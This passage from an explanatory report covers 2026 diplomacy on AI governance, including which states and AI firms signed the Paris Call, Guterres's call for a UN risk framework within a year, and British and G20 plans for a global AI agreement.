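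Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore supported the September statement, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. France and Canada signed the Paris Call, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out.

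Guterres suggested that countries could begin with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He is stepping down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026) and will leave office before his one-year deadline arrives, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China.

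Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he, too, wanted to broker a global AI agreement, during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce was set to expire on 10 January 2027.
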